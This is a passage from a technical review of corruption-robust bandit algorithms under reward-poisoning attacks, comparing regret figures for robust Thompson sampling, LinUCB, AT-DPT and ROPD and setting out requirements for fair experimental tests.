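Robust Thompson sampling, from *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024), had the same difficulty in problems without features. With five actions and 500 rounds, the paper's rule for unknown corruption gives a tolerance of about 12.7. At that tolerance, the algorithm's regret on clean rewards was 49, compared with 9 for ordinary Thompson sampling. Sasnauskas and colleagues had to reduce the tolerance to 0.5 to get good results.

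AT-DPT did far better under attack than any version of LinUCB, but it had been trained on problems with the same ten action vectors, parameters from the same distribution and attackers of the same type. Its training data also included the best action for each problem. LinUCB starts every problem without any of this information. The comparison did not include CW-OFUL.

#### How strong the attackers were

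LinUCB had a regret of 49 against an attacker trained on the robust version with C̄ = 1.2T, compared with 35 against the attacker trained on LinUCB itself. Learned attackers can thus fall well short of the strongest possible attack. In the tests without features, raising the limit on the attack from 3 to 5 reduced Thompson sampling's regret from 94 to 65, although an attacker with the higher limit could still have used the weaker attack.

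All the attackers in the linear table add fixed amounts to the rewards. For problems without features, Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, which take the learner's past choices into account. With attacks in 10% of rounds, the regret of Thompson sampling was 27 against a fixed attacker and 91 against an adaptive one. AT-DPT trained only against fixed attackers had a regret of 14 against a fixed attacker and 45 against an adaptive one. Training it against adaptive attackers reduced its regret against them to about 22, but raised its regret on clean rewards from about 12 to 17.

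### A robust method with resource limits

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, study problems in which every action uses limited resources, as when each advertisement draws on a budget. Corruption can alter the records of both rewards and resource use. Their method, ROPD, estimates both with a linear model for each action, widens its confidence intervals to allow for a given limit on corruption, and penalizes each action for the resources it uses.

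The main experiment had three actions, two resources and 20,000 rounds. Only three of the 20 features affected the rewards. The attack targeted up to 1,000 rounds in which the first action was the best choice, lowering that action's reward by 0.20 and raising its recorded use of each resource by 0.10. Wang, Li and colleagues count this as 0.40 of corruption per round, for a total of up to 400. They ran each algorithm 20 times, using the same contexts, noise and attacks for all the algorithms. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best achievable reward, which was 12,450.

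| | Non-robust version | ROPD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no allowance for corruption | 0.756% | 0.756% |
| Corruption of 400, ROPD given this limit | 2.008% | 1.333% |
| Increase over a clean run with the same settings | 1.252 points | 1.153 points |

At the highest corruption level, ROPD lost about 166 in reward and the non-robust version lost 250. Judging by the last row, little of this difference seems to come from resistance to corruption. Subtracting the increase caused by corruption from ROPD's regret under attack gives 0.180% for a clean run with the allowance of 400. ROPD's wider intervals therefore reduced regret from 0.756% to 0.180% even with accurate records. That reduction accounts for about 0.58 of the 0.68 percentage points between the two methods, and the smaller effect of corruption for only 0.10.

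The non-robust version probably did worse because it explored too little in this problem. Wang, Li and colleagues kept the constants that set its width fixed in all comparisons, so a better width might have closed most of the gap. In another experiment with 40,000 rounds, they corrupted only the resource records, and the increase over a matched clean run was slightly smaller for the non-robust version (0.540 points) than for the robust one (0.554).

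Wang, Li and colleagues also tested Shared-Grid, which does not need a corruption limit, over 80,000 rounds. Corruption of 4,000 raised its regret by 1.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the non-robust version. Comparing different limits adds to Shared-Grid's regret even on clean data, and they do not claim that its total regret is lower.

### What a fair test needs

The baseline should be LinUCB with a tuned confidence width. Otherwise a robust method can win simply because its wider ellipsoid suits the problem, as the results for ROPD suggest. Every algorithm should get the same amount of tuning, on separate data and without access to the attack used in the final test, since an operator would not know that attack in advance. A comparison of robust methods alone, like the heavy-tailed experiment of Tani and Futami, cannot show whether the benefits of robustness outweigh its drawbacks.

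Each setting needs a clean run and a corrupted run with the same tolerance. In Sasnauskas and colleagues' full results, the robust version with the middle tolerance has a regret of 34 on clean rewards but only 17 when 10% of rounds are attacked. The attack itself is very unlikely to have halved the regret. The tolerance depends on the share of attacked rounds, and the clean run probably used the higher value meant for attacks on 40% of rounds.

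The adversary should know the algorithm and react to its choices. It does not always need to be trained, because the lower-bound proofs suggest a simple attack that reports a low reward whenever the learner picks the best action, until the allowed corruption is used up. It is better to test each algorithm against several attacks and report its highest regret. All algorithms should face the same total corruption, because altering the same share of rounds can produce different totals for different learners.

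The total amount of corruption also matters. Ding and colleagues ran their tests for a million rounds with 20 actions, ten features and a corruption total of 100, well below √T. Their RobustBandit algorithm had lower regret than LinUCB under both reward attacks they tried, although its own regret bound is vacuous for these numbers. Sasnauskas and colleagues' attackers could make changes totaling far more than √T. Results at one of these levels are weak evidence about the other, so a test should include totals both below and above the tolerance.

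Experimenters must score each algorithm on true rewards, even when it learns from corrupted ones. In a simulation, they know θ* and can compute the regret directly. With recorded visits, replay evaluation can show the algorithm an altered reward but count the original one in its score. The log may contain false clicks, so experimenters should audit a sample of it first.
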